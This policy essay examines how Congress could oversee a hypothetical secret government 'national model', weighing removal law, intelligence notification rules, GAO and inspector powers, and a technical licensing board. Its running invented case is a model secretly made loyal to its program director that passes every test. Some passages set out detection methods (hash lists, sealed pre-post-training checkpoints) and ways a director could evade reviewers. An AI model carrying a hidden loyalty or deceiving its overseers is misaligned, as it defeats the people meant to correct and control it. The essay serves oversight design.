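A reviewer of AI models could not plausibly claim to belong to the tradition of the early national banks. Even the Federal Reserve's protection has uncertain limits. The Court kept Lisa Cook, a governor accused of mortgage fraud, in office partly because the administration had denied her due process, but Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* notes that the justices declined to define "cause".

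The Court's usual remedy for an unconstitutional removal limit is also bad for a reviewer, because it strikes out the limit and leaves the agency's powers in place. Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, warned that powers Congress had given to protected agencies would now in effect belong to the President. The President would likewise control the reviewer's license, which would still look to the agencies like an independent finding. Congress could prepare for this by making permission to use the national model expire if a court voids the reviewer's protection. Both houses would then have to decide whether to trust a reviewer the President controls.

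### What recent dismissals did to oversight

On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. They included Robert Storch, the Defense Department's inspector general, whose office would have been an obvious place to report a disloyal model at the Pentagon. The President gave Congress neither the 30 days' notice nor the detailed, case-specific reasons that, according to Law & Crime, the law had required since 2022.

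Eight of the inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the President had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them. According to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025), she wrote that losing 30 days of work was not irreparable harm. The case was still open in August 2026. Thirty days may be a minor loss for an inspector general with years of work ahead, but the whole review in the invented case lasts only 30 days.

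The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which advises the President and Congress on counterterrorism programs, is a closer comparison. It has five seats and needs three members to act. In January 2025 the White House told its three Democrats to resign or lose their jobs. According to The Record, this left one Republican, who could not open or close projects, though the staff could continue work already approved. The law didn't require any surveillance program to wait until the board had enough members again.

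Two of the three, the cybersecurity lawyer Travis LeBlanc and the computer scientist Edward Felten, sued. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reports that Judge Reggie Walton declared their dismissals void on May 21, about four months after they lost their posts. A reviewer dismissed on day 21 who won as quickly would get her job back around day 140, more than three months after the model entered service.

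Walton's order lasted only six weeks before the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended it on July 1 in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The law creating the board didn't mention removal, and the judges would infer protection from removal only for a body that decides cases, as a court does. They also rejected the argument that the dismissals left the board without a quorum. In October the court put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). The appeal was still on hold in January 2026.

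By then Felten's time on the board was almost over. His term had expired in January 2025, and the law let him stay for up to a year while he awaited a successor. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* puts the end of that year at January 29, 2026, five months before the Supreme Court ruled.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, is closer than either of these bodies to a reviewer with the power to block. By statute, the President could remove its members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, who said he had been given no cause. Hanson does not appear to have sued, and after *Slaughter* he would be unlikely to win, since the commission issues licenses and binding rules. The three dissenting justices in that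 case listed nuclear energy first among the work that Congress and past Presidents had kept at a distance from party politics.

### The conflict between blocking and job security

These rulings seem to leave Congress with a choice between a reviewer that can block and a reviewer that can't be dismissed. The argument has three premises:

1. A power to block deployment is executive power.
2. The President must be able to remove anyone who holds executive power.
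3. A body that answers to Congress is safe from the President but may only advise.

Someone who wants a reviewer with both a veto and a secure job has to find a weakness in at least one of them.

#### Whether blocking is executive power

In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court named binding rules, in-house judgments and lawsuits as the FTC's executive powers, all of which affect private people and companies. A reviewer of the national model would regulate only a part of the government. Congress's lawyers could argue that such review is closer to an internal audit than to law enforcement.

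The argument is unlikely to succeed, because *Bowsher* also concerned the government's own affairs. *Slaughter* also emphasizes that most early state governors could act only with a council's consent, and that the Constitution rejected that arrangement. A President who needs a board's signature before his own agencies can use a model is in much the same position as those governors.

Recommendations don't raise this problem. A report-and-wait rule probably doesn't either, if the wait is the same length whether the report is good or bad. In that case, Congress imposes the delay and the reviewer only supplies information. If the reviewer could prolong the wait by withholding its report, a court might well treat that as a veto.

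#### Whether the reviewer must be removable

The D.C. Circuit treated members of the privacy board as principal officers, the highest rank, because they reported only to the President. Any reviewer who reported only to the President would have the same rank, so making reviewers independent of other officials would expose them to dismissal at will.

Congress could instead place the reviewer under a superior, making her an inferior officer like the prosecutor in *Morrison*. But the President could dismiss the superior, who might have authority to overrule her. Inferior officers may also be losing their protection from dismissal. In March 2026, in a case brought by two immigration judges, the board that hears federal employees' cases accepted the administration's argument that the attorney general can dismiss such officers without restriction. The full federal appeals court that reviews the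 board's decisions agreed in June to hear the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing* (2026).

Judges offer firmer protection because the President can't dismiss federal judges with life tenure, including those who approve secret surveillance. Congress could require the national model to have the approval of such a judge, who would first hear the reviewer's evidence. If the President dismissed the reviewer, the judge could refuse approval for lack of evidence. However, federal judges may do only judicial work. They have issued warrants for centuries, but nobody has asked them to certify software for the President's use, and the Supreme Court might decide that this isn't a judge's job.

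#### Whether a secure body can only advise

Under *Slaughter*, Congress may create independent agencies to assist it with its own functions, but may not impose them on the President. An advisory reviewer in the legislative branch could therefore be protected from removal by the President, as the head of Congress's audit office is. However, under *Bowsher*, that reviewer could not also hold a binding veto.

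The privacy board lost its members even though it was only advisory, but it belonged to the executive branch and its statute didn't limit removal. Congress can avoid both weaknesses. The D.C. Circuit didn't decide whether an explicit limit on removal would have been valid for an advisory board inside the executive branch. What survives of *Humphrey's Executor* gives Congress an argument that it would, but putting the reviewer outside the executive branch would be safer than relying on that argument.

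A legislative reviewer would still depend on Congress and on the executive, which would decide who holds a clearance. The Chief Justice observed that agencies shielded from the President often become more subservient to Congress. A committee chairman who wanted the program's spending in his state could pressure the reviewer.

### The case for presidential control

The three premises mostly hold, and the second has some benefits. If reviewers wrongly kept a useful model out of service and soldiers died as a result, voters could punish the President but not the reviewers. Reviewers may also have interests of their own. According to Justice Gorsuch, Humphrey got his job through party loyalty and perhaps his links with lumber companies that the FTC had embarrassed. A reviewer who was secretly helping the program's director would be dangerous if nobody could dismiss her.

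Presidential control is also the quickest remedy in the invented case as first described. The model is loyal to the director, so a President who learned of this and wanted an honest model could dismiss him the same day. A strong removal limit for everyone in the program would protect the director from dismissal.

A limit that permits dismissal for misconduct partly answers this, because the President could still dismiss a corrupt reviewer. A deeper objection is that voters can't discover misconduct inside a classified model, so elections provide little check on it. This weakens one of the majority's reasons for having a single President, Alexander Hamilton's argument that the public can more easily discover misconduct when one person is responsible. And if the model serves the President, or someone he wants to keep, he has both a motive to dismiss the reviewer and the power to do it.

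This is a good reason for Congress to want to protect the reviewer from removal, but it doesn't make that protection lawful. It is safer for Congress to accept that the President can dismiss the reviewer and to make sure he gains nothing by doing so.

### Ways to disable a reviewer and ways to prevent it

A President can weaken the body without the publicity of a dismissal by leaving seats empty, cutting the budget, moving the best staff elsewhere or withdrawing their clearances. The table matches each method with a safeguard. The last column is a judgment about a hypothetical law, since no court has ruled on one like it.

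| Method | Safeguard | Would it survive current law? |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the members | No deployment without a quorum | Probably, though a President would challenge it |
| Leave seats empty | Members serve until the Senate confirms a successor | Yes, if the President can still dismiss them |
| Let terms run out together | Fixed terms that end in different years | Yes, but they don't prevent dismissal |
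| Act before Congress notices | Automatic notice of every vacancy | Yes, as notice; a compulsory wait before dismissal is doubtful |
| Cut the budget | Several years' money, paid without a request | Yes, though the executive may still try to withhold it |
| Transfer or reclassify staff | The reviewer hires its own staff and must agree to transfers | Uncertain |
| Withdraw clearances | The review period stops until a replacement starts | Probably |

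#### Terms and continued service

Fixed terms no longer keep anyone in office against the President's wishes. The majority in *Slaughter* described Madison's plan for a Treasury official as a term of years that the President could cut short. Terms remain useful because the Senate votes on each new one, and staggering them prevents a whole board from leaving at once. Because expiring terms create vacancies, members should stay until the Senate confirms a successor, without the one-year limit that applied to Felten. The existing reviewers would then remain if the President nominated no one.

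#### Notice to Congress

The 2022 law on inspectors general required the President to give notice of a removal, and when he ignored that duty, a judge found no effective remedy. A better law would put the duty on the review body's own staff. Within 24 hours of losing a member for any reason, they would notify the intelligence committees and list the reviews in progress. The President could still dismiss members, so he would have little ground for a constitutional objection. The law could also bar any deployment for 30 days after a vacancy, which would give Congress time to read the notice and would delay the President's own plans if he dismissed a member just before a planned deployment.

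#### Money and staff

Congress can appropriate money for several years at a time or provide a permanent source. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency in *Seila Law*, which draws its money from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote. But the bureau has to request the money, and in February 2025 its acting head, a Trump appointee, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. The national model's reviewer should receive its funding on a fixed date, whether or not anyone requests it.

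Staff are harder to protect. Ordinary federal employees have legal protection against dismissal, but it doesn't cover people in certain positions that shape policy. Justice Gorsuch noted that a 2026 rule moved tens of thousands more positions into that category. An administration could add the review body's machine-learning specialists by arguing that approving a model is policy. A law could state that their jobs are technical, but the Congressional Research Service warns that *Slaughter* may have implications for civil service protections in general. An administration couldn't use this method against staff employed by Congress.

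#### No reviewer, no deployment

The most valuable safeguard is a rule that the national model may not be deployed while the reviewer is unable to act. Dismissing the reviewer would then halt its deployment, whereas the programs the privacy board oversaw could continue after its members were dismissed.

Vacancies on a board help whoever benefits from inaction. Without a quorum, the NLRB can't decide appeals from its judges' rulings, and Proskauer's *Removable at Will* explains that this can stall cases indefinitely, which helps an employer who wants to delay a ruling. The President wants the national model to run, so Congress should require it to stay switched off while the review board is empty.

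Whether a voting rule protects a review board from removals depends on its details. Suppose the board has five members, with no more than three from one party, and needs four votes to approve a model. If the President dismissed the two members of the other party, the remaining three couldn't approve a model. He would have to nominate replacements and persuade the Senate to confirm them. Only confirmed members should count toward the four votes, because otherwise he could fill the seats with temporary appointees the same day.

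The rule also has to cover models already in service. Otherwise the President could wait for one approval, dismiss the board and use that version for years with nobody monitoring it. But if every copy were switched off as soon as a member resigned, the country's enemies or a stubborn group of senators could easily deprive the intelligence agencies of the model. A compromise would immediately bar retraining the approved version or giving it new instructions, and would end permission to use it after 90 days unless the board was functioning again. The emergency override would remain available for a real crisis.

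The Congressional Research Service lists quorum and supermajority rules among the options *Slaughter* leaves to Congress, and says the Supreme Court has never questioned generally applicable rules of procedure for agencies. It also warns that quorum and supermajority rules may make an agency slow or unable to act. In this case, the delay would hold up a program awaiting the board's approval, which gives the President a reason to keep the board staffed.

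The President could raise serious objections, including that the rule punishes him for using a constitutional power and that the party limit restricts whom he may nominate. Congress's best reply is that the rule sets a condition on the use of a model that Congress pays for, much as an expiring authorization does, and doesn't keep any official in office. If a court struck down the party limit, the quorum and four-vote requirements could remain.

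The rule has one large gap. A President whose party firmly controls the Senate could dismiss all five members, have five loyal replacements confirmed within weeks, and receive a properly signed license. To guard against this, someone outside the executive branch would need to have seen the original board's findings. The reviewer's complete reports should therefore go to the intelligence committees as soon as they are finished, before anyone has a reason to dismiss the people who wrote them.

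## Congressional committees with technical staff

Under several of the safeguards above, a reviewer reports findings to the intelligence committees of Congress. Those committees could also review the model themselves. The President can't dismiss their members or staff, and they already receive classified information about the programs they oversee. But they learn less about some programs than the law seems to require, and they employ few people who could examine a model.

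### How the committees learn of secret programs

Members of Congress don't go through vetting. A 2012 Air Force instruction quoted by the Federation of American Scientists treats their clearances as automatic once they take their seats. Their staff do need clearances. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), a representative may have no more than two cleared aides, and those aides may not see sensitive compartmented information, which covers intelligence sources and methods. A committee's chair decides which of its staff positions need a clearance. Both chambers' procedures also cover consultants and contractors, so a committee could have an outside machine-learning specialist cleared without creating a new office.

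The President must keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones still being planned. Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) explains that in practice each agency decides which of its activities are significant enough to report, and generally has 14 days to report them. The criteria include new collection techniques and anything likely to have a major impact on national security. A model that drafts assessments does not collect intelligence, so to avoid reporting it, an agency would only have to argue that its impact was not major.

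Some notices go to very few people.

| Activity | Who in Congress learns the details | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary intelligence activity | Both intelligence committees | Law |
| Especially sensitive intelligence activity | The 4 senior members of those committees | Custom |
| Covert action under restricted notice | The same 4 and the 4 party leaders | Law |
| Pentagon special access program | The defense committees, and the intelligence committees if it concerns intelligence | Law and Pentagon policy |
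| Waived special access program | The 8 senior members of the defense committees | Law |

When notice of a covert action is restricted, the President must let the full intelligence committees see the authorization after 180 days or explain why not. But covert action means secretly influencing events abroad, which doesn't describe training a model at home. An agency would more likely use the custom of telling only four people, which has no time limit because no law created it.

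Representative Jane Harman complained in 2006 that leaders briefed on covert action "cannot take notes, seek the advice of their counsel" or discuss the matter with committee colleagues. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress*, these limits seem to be a convention rather than a binding rule. A senator who accepted them could not ask an engineer whether the tests the national model had reportedly passed were adequate.

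The invented program is a special access program. If the Pentagon ran it, the Secretary of Defense could waive the usual reports to Congress by deciding that they would harm national security. The U.S. Code would then require him to give the details to only eight members of Congress, the chairs and senior minority members of the House and Senate Armed Services and Appropriations committees.

### What Congress received in 2026

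In April, OpenAI and Anthropic gave House Homeland Security Committee staff separate classified briefings on their new models with advanced hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. In May, Anthropic demonstrated its Mythos model live at a closed briefing for the same committee. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that the committee's top Democrat and both leaders of its cybersecurity subcommittee couldn't attend, and that Democrats were asking for a classified briefing as well.

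A demonstration can show members what a model is able to do, but it is unlikely to reveal a hidden loyalty, because the developer arranges the session. The companies came voluntarily, but Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), who sits on the Armed Services Committee, complained in a July letter to the Defense Secretary that the Pentagon had not given Congress details of its agreements with eight AI companies. She said it had disclosed only that the agreements allowed all "lawful operational use" on classified systems. She asked for the full contracts, the safeguards in them and the department's own tests of the models' accuracy, and gave the Secretary two weeks to respond.

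By August the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures while lawmakers attacked its "ad-hoc" strategy, according to Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*. In the autumn Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia asked for a closed briefing on the President's use of chatbots, including the contracts behind it and any past incidents. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that they also cited two cases they considered misuse of AI: an American attack that hit a primary school in Iran, and preparations to stop a ship that the armed forces had misidentified.

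Warren, Raskin and Garcia belonged to the minority party, so no one had to answer their letters. A committee's majority or chair issues its subpoenas. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and plan more oversight of AI, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). They will be able to subpoena contracts that they could only request in 2026, but they will still need someone who can examine a model.

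### The Senate's inspectors on the CIA's computers

Congress has once tried something close to the inspection a national model would need. In March 2009 the Senate intelligence committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate the CIA's secret detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. The CIA would not send its files to the Senate, so the committee's staff had to read them in a building the agency leased in northern Virginia, on a computer network the agency had set up. The CIA agreed to keep part of the network separate for the committee's work. CIA contractors read each document before releasing it, and the staff eventually received more than six million pages, without an index.

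Senator Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, told the Senate in March 2014 that her staff had noticed in 2010 that documents they had already read were missing. CIA personnel had removed about 870 documents or pages in February 2010 and about 50 more in May. By her account, the agency first denied removing them, then blamed the contractors, then said the White House had ordered it, which the White House denied.

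The staff had also found drafts of an internal CIA review that supported some of their conclusions. Part of the drafts later disappeared from the network too, but the staff had printed a portion and taken it to a safe in the Senate. The CIA maintained that the staff should never have seen the drafts. CIA employees searched the committee's side of the network to find out how the staff had got them, and the agency's acting general counsel reported the staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes.

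In July 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that five employees, two lawyers and three computer specialists, had improperly accessed the committee's files or arranged for others to do so. He also found that the agency's security office had searched the staff's emails on the network, and that the criminal referral rested on inaccurate information. John Brennan, the CIA director, who had earlier dismissed the accusation of spying, apologized. The Justice Department opened no criminal case, and a review board that Brennan had appointed recommended no discipline.

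The staff nevertheless finished their full report, which runs to more than 6,700 pages, and the committee published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014. The executive couldn't dismiss these inspectors, and its interference delayed and embarrassed them but didn't stop them, though delay alone would have been enough to stop a reviewer who had only 30 days.

Inspectors of a national model could also take a precaution based on the printed pages in the Senate safe. They can't take the weights with them, but they can take the hashes that identify each file. If they listed the hashes of every saved version on the first day and kept the list in the Senate, the program could not later replace a version without their noticing. The program could still refuse to show them a version, but they would know which one was missing.

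### Technical staff, past and present

From 1972 to 1995 Congress had its own technical agency, the Office of Technology Assessment. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw its work. In its last years the office had about 140 full-time staff and a budget of about $22 million a year. It produced some 750 studies in all.

In 1988 the congressional Office of Technology Assessment concluded that President Reagan's planned missile defense system had a significant chance of failing catastrophically in its first real battle, partly because nobody could test the software under realistic conditions. The public version of the study left out material that the Pentagon considered classified. The study shows that congressional experts could assess secret technology and contradict the executive branch about it. But the office's staff worked mainly from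 documents, interviews and expert panels, and their larger studies took a year or more.

A new Republican majority stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 but never repealed the law that created it. Congress could therefore revive it with an appropriation, which is one of Forethought's proposals. In 1997, the Senate intelligence committee formed a group of outside technical advisers, who warned it that the NSA was falling behind changes in communications. Part-time advisers can judge a plan or a budget, but they are unlikely to be free for a month's work in a secure room.

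Most of the technical expertise left in Congress is at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which has roughly 3,500 employees. Its science and technology team started in 2019 with about 50 people and has grown to more than 100. The team covers every technology that Congress asks about, from vaccines to satellites, so only some of its members work on AI. In 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's $812 million budget almost in half, but Congress kept it level.

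Twenty-six representatives, seven of them Republicans, founded a caucus on AI safety in November 2026. They plan to gather developers and independent experts to brief lawmakers after AI security incidents, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026). Because a House caucus has no budget or staff of its own, it could not serve as a technical office, though it could promote one.

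A small inspection team would cost little by comparison. Suppose it had ten specialists at $400,000 each for pay, benefits, offices and security, and bought the 64 chips needed to run two versions of the model at once for $30,000 each:

10 × $400,000 = $4 million a year

64 × $30,000 = about $1.9 million once

The first year would cost about $6 million, excluding servers and electricity, which is little more than a quarter of the old office's annual budget in 1995 dollars. Hiring would be harder, because Congress caps most staff salaries at a little over $200,000 and frontier AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much.

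### The GAO's limits and its disputed leadership

The team could belong to the GAO, which already has cleared auditors and a right to most agencies' records. Forethought recommends expanding the GAO's capacity to audit AI in national security. But the GAO's rights are weakest in intelligence. It can usually sue an agency that withholds records, but not when they concern activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. A 2011 directive from the Director of National Intelligence also generally denies the GAO information for reviews of core intelligence work, including analysis and analytical techniques. Because the national model would write intelligence analysis, its director could cite the directive to refuse the GAO access, and Congress would have to override the directive by law.

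The GAO's head, the Comptroller General, has unusually strong job protection. The term lasts 15 years, and the President can't dismiss the Comptroller General. Only Congress can, by impeachment or by a joint resolution for a stated cause, though the President can veto the resolution. The President chooses the Comptroller General from candidates recommended by a commission of ten members of Congress, and the Senate must confirm the choice.

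The choice of a comptroller general to lead the GAO became a partisan fight in late 2026. Gene Dodaro's term had ended in December 2025, and Orice Brown, a GAO official he had designated, became acting head on December 30 (GAO, *Comptroller General*). On November 16, 2026, President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House budget office (Rosenberg, 2026, *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role*). The GAO had repeatedly found that the administration had illegally withheld money, and the budget office disputed the findings. Ueland's boss, Russell Vought, once said that the GAO "shouldn't exist" (FedScoop, *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’*). Ueland told senators that he would be impartial.

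A Senate committee advanced Ueland's nomination on December 1, eight to seven along party lines. FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote* quotes the committee's top Democrat, Gary Peters, as saying that the selection commission never met. RedState's *Schumer Melts Down After Trump Ignores Democrats, Makes Long-Awaited Move* (2026) gives the other side, which is that the commission's six Republicans sent the President three names and the law doesn't explicitly require the parties to agree. Republicans were hurrying because they lose control of the Senate in January. But *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee* (Heckman, 2026) reports that Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, was keeping Ueland out of a group vote on nominees. In early December the full Senate had not confirmed Ueland, and Brown still ran the agency.

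No one can know in advance whether Ueland would be as independent as he promised. The weakness is in the office itself, because a President who can't dismiss the auditor may still be able to appoint one he trusts. If that auditor ignored a disloyal model, his long term would protect him from a later Congress. A party that controlled both Congress and the White House could remove him, as the budget analyst Bobby Kogan points out in Talking Points Memo's *GAOing Very Strongly* (2026), but it could also remove an honest auditor it found inconvenient.

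### A standing staff with access to the weights

A team that worked directly for the intelligence committees would avoid the limits the GAO faces on intelligence matters and would not depend on one presidential appointee. Congress could create the team by law and give it the reserved places, locked room and computers described earlier. The team would have to work inside the program's building, because both chambers' secure rooms for top secret papers lack the chips to run a national model.

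The armed services committees should share the team, because otherwise officials could avoid inspection of a program by making it a military activity. The Congressional Research Service notes past concern in Congress that the military had kept operations from the intelligence committees by labelling them preparation for combat. The law should also preserve the team's access to any program whose usual reporting to Congress has been waived, even if only eight members may know about it.

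The executive could still cite *Egan* and refuse to admit the team, and a lawsuit would take longer than any 30-day review. Congress's practical remedy is to withhold funding from a program that does not admit inspectors.

### Blocking with money and time

Neither the committees nor their staff can hold a legal veto over deployment after *Chadha* and *Bowsher*, but they can still penalize an agency that ignores them. Agencies customarily ask the appropriations committees before moving money between programs, because the same committees write the next year's budget. This kind of threat works better on officials who expect to need the committees again than on a President determined to use the model immediately.

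Congress already has a report-and-wait rule for special access programs. A Pentagon program may not begin until the defense committees have received notice and 30 days have passed. The rule applies when a program starts, so in the invented case the wait ended long before the model was ready. For nuclear security programs, the U.S. Code lets the official in charge waive the wait.

A rule for the national model should apply to every new version and have no waiver beyond the emergency override. Congress often withholds part of an agency's budget until a condition is met, which is called fencing. It could bar spending on a new version until 60 days after the program gives the inspectors full access. The waiting period would be the same whatever the inspectors found, so their opinion would not bind the executive. A director who denied them access would only delay the launch.

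During the 60 days, Congress could add a ban on the model to a bill that has to pass. Forethought points out that such a ban is easier to add to the annual defense and intelligence bills. A President would find it harder to veto the whole defense budget than a separate bill about one model.

Everyone else in Congress can use the same tactic. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) reports that by late November 2026, three weeks before government funding was due to run out, negotiators were deadlocked over the size of the defense budget, and some Democrats wanted to use the funding bill to end the war in Iran. A ban on a secret model would have had to compete with those demands, and the few members who knew the reason for the ban could not have explained it to the rest.

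If the President used the model despite the ban, the GAO could declare the spending illegal but couldn't sue to stop it, because its power to sue covers only money that the executive wrongly withholds.

### Party loyalty and leaks

The President cannot dismiss members of Congress, but their committee posts depend on their party. In January 2025 Speaker Mike Johnson removed Mike Turner, a fellow Republican, as chair of the House intelligence committee. Turner said that Johnson had cited "concerns from Mar-a-Lago", Donald Trump's Florida home, but Johnson denied that the decision was Trump's. A chair can lose the post within a day, and committee staff can lose their jobs whenever the chair changes.

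The interrogation study also became partisan. Republicans on the committee withdrew from it in 2009, after the Justice Department reopened criminal inquiries into CIA interrogators. The committee had voted 14 to 1 to start the study but approved the finished report by 9 to 6. When Republicans took over in 2015, the new chair asked the executive branch to return its copies of the full report, and several agencies returned theirs in 2017.

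If the national model served the President, a committee chair from his party would have reasons not to investigate it, and a chair from the other party would have reasons to exaggerate a doubtful result. The former Office of Technology Assessment's board, which was evenly divided between the parties, is the best available precedent for limiting both risks. The chair and the senior minority member could jointly hire the inspectors for fixed terms, and either could order a review. Both would receive the complete findings on the same day. The inspectors would choose the tests and repeat any that gave a positive result before reporting it, so the senior minority member could start an inquiry but couldn't dictate its result.

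Equal numbers would not make the findings persuasive to everyone. In a letter quoted by FedScoop, 540 former GAO employees warned that if one party regards the agency's leadership as partisan, "even the strongest evidence becomes easy to dismiss." That danger is greater for a secret model, because most people judging the evidence could never see it.

Leaks are also a reasonable worry. Members of Congress receive secrets without vetting, and the Constitution protects what they say in Congress. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing, and nobody could prosecute him for it. In 2018 the Senate intelligence committee's former head of security pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters. Executive officials leak too, and nobody has published a reliable comparison of leaks from the two branches.

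The objection is much stronger against letting many members see how the model works than against giving access to ten vetted specialists in a room that no device may leave. Those specialists would pose about the same risk as ten more employees of the program. Members need the findings, which can usually leave out technical secrets.

A 1976 Senate resolution also lets the Senate intelligence committee vote to disclose classified information. If the President objects within five days, the full Senate decides. The committee didn't use this procedure for the interrogation study, and instead spent months arguing with the executive branch over redactions. Still, the possibility of disclosure gives a program's director a reason to take the committee's private findings seriously.

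### The invented case

Suppose the law stays as it was at the end of 2026 and the Secretary of Defense has waived normal reporting. Eight members of Congress know that the national model exists. A few days before it enters service on day 30, they hear that it has passed every test. None of them can bring a machine-learning expert, and the program's staff answer the members' questions truthfully, to the best of their knowledge.

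If there is a standing technical team and the spending rule is in force, the inspectors enter their room on day 1 and take the list of hashes to the Senate that evening. They find the loyalty on day 20 and repeat the result on an earlier version by day 24. The four senior members of the intelligence committees read the report the next morning. The money to run the model can't be spent until day 61, so launching it on day 30 as planned would be illegal.

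The model serves the director, and the President has no reason to want that. Once the committee leaders show him two summaries of the same complaint, one naming the director and one naming somebody else, he could dismiss the director that afternoon. If the summaries favored the President instead, the inspectors would have the same evidence and Congress would have the same 60 days, but Congress would have to pass the ban over his veto before the money was released.

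## An independent technical board

Congress could also create an agency whose only job is to examine the national model. Its members would be executive officers, so they could lawfully hold a licensing power that Congress can't give its own staff. Two American nuclear agencies show how such a board might work. One oversees secret weapons plants but can only advise, while the other licenses commercial reactors and can refuse to grant a license.

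### The Hastings-Woodhouse design

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes such a board in detail. The paper assumes that the American government has taken over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work, and put it into a single project. It takes no position on whether the government should do this.

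The board's members would be civilians with the technical knowledge to judge a model's safety, and all would vote. Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts this with the Interim Committee of 1945, which advised the President on atomic weapons and consulted four physicists who had no vote. An act of Congress would let the board permit or forbid the project's main steps. Members would have the same access to data centers, information and staff as on-site contractors, and they could order the technical teams to report to them.

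The project would need the board's approval at four checkpoints:

- before pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text;
- after pre-training and before post-training, which shapes how the model behaves;
- before anyone uses the model inside the project;
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power.

At each checkpoint the technical teams would present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. If they couldn't make the case, the project would stop, even if nobody had shown the model was dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses are likely.

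A simple majority could approve changes that are easy to reverse, such as a new test. Using a new model internally, or resuming training after a pause, would take a supermajority. Suppose the board has five members, a supermajority is four votes, and each member independently has a 20% chance of being under the director's influence. The chance that the director controls at least three votes is about 6%, and the chance that he controls at least four is 0.7%. But requiring four votes also lets any two members block an honest model. If each member had a 20% chance of mistakenly refusing an honest model, the board would wrongly refuse 26% of them, compared with 6% under a simple majority. The real risks wouldn't be independent, since one President might have chosen all five members.

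The board would judge only technical safety and leave strategy to elected officials. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that the two overlap, because fear of a foreign rival can change how much risk seems acceptable.

### When the program's leaders are the suspects

The paper does not cover the danger of concentrated power. It mainly covers models that escape control or help people cause mass harm, and the project's leaders would normally want to know about either problem. A director who had planted a loyalty in the model would not want anyone to find it, so several parts of the design would have to change.

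| Part of the design | As published | If the director is a suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Part of the project's leadership | A separate agency with its own staff |
| Access | The same as on-site contractors | Everything the law lists |
| Evidence | The project's safety case | The board's own tests as well |
| Reports of danger | To leaders and internal auditors | To the board, without the director's approval |
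| Orders to pause | Through one contact in the project | Directly to the people who run the machines |
| Mandate | Technical safety | Technical safety, including secret loyalties by name |

Giving the board the same access as contractors is too weak, because the program decides what each contractor needs to see. The director could withhold the relevant training data from every contractor and truthfully say that he was treating the board no worse. The board needs the detailed access clause described earlier.

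Honest engineers can also write a convincing safety case for a disloyal model. In the invented case, the model has passed all the program's tests, and most of the staff may believe in it. The board would need its own specialists and computers to look for what the safety case left out.

Hastings-Woodhouse would let even junior staff halt a training run, with longer pauses needing more senior approval and the board making the final decision. This power becomes more valuable if the director is under suspicion, because an engineer who noticed odd training examples about him could stop the run without first asking permission. But any halt, including one ordered by the President, would pass through a single contact. If the director chose that person, he could make sure the President's order arrived late.

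The second checkpoint, sealed just before post-training, would also give the board a baseline. A director who wanted the model to be loyal to him would probably add that loyalty during post-training, so the sealed copy would show how the model treated him earlier. A model that has had only pre-training continues documents and doesn't reliably answer questions, so the board's staff could give both versions the opening of a misconduct report and compare how they finish it.

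The law should set conditions for a loyalty safety case that the program can meet. For example, it could require a complete record of the training data, sealed copies from every checkpoint, and no unexplained difference in how the model treats the officials on the board's list. A board that demanded proof that the model had no hidden loyalties could never approve one. A numerical limit wouldn't work either. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the rule that a nuclear reactor's design must keep the expected frequency of large-scale core meltdowns below one in 10,000 years, but nobody can calculate a similar figure for hidden loyalties.

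### An inspector general or an evaluation office

Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests a special inspector general with technical staff, modeled on the offices Congress created to oversee the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank rescue. The inspector general would check whether the project followed its own safety rules, while the board made the decisions. An inspector general is better suited than the board to investigating people, because the office can demand records and receive complaints from staff, but it cannot block a model. The two could work together, with the inspector general finding out who ordered an odd set of training examples and the board testing what the examples did.

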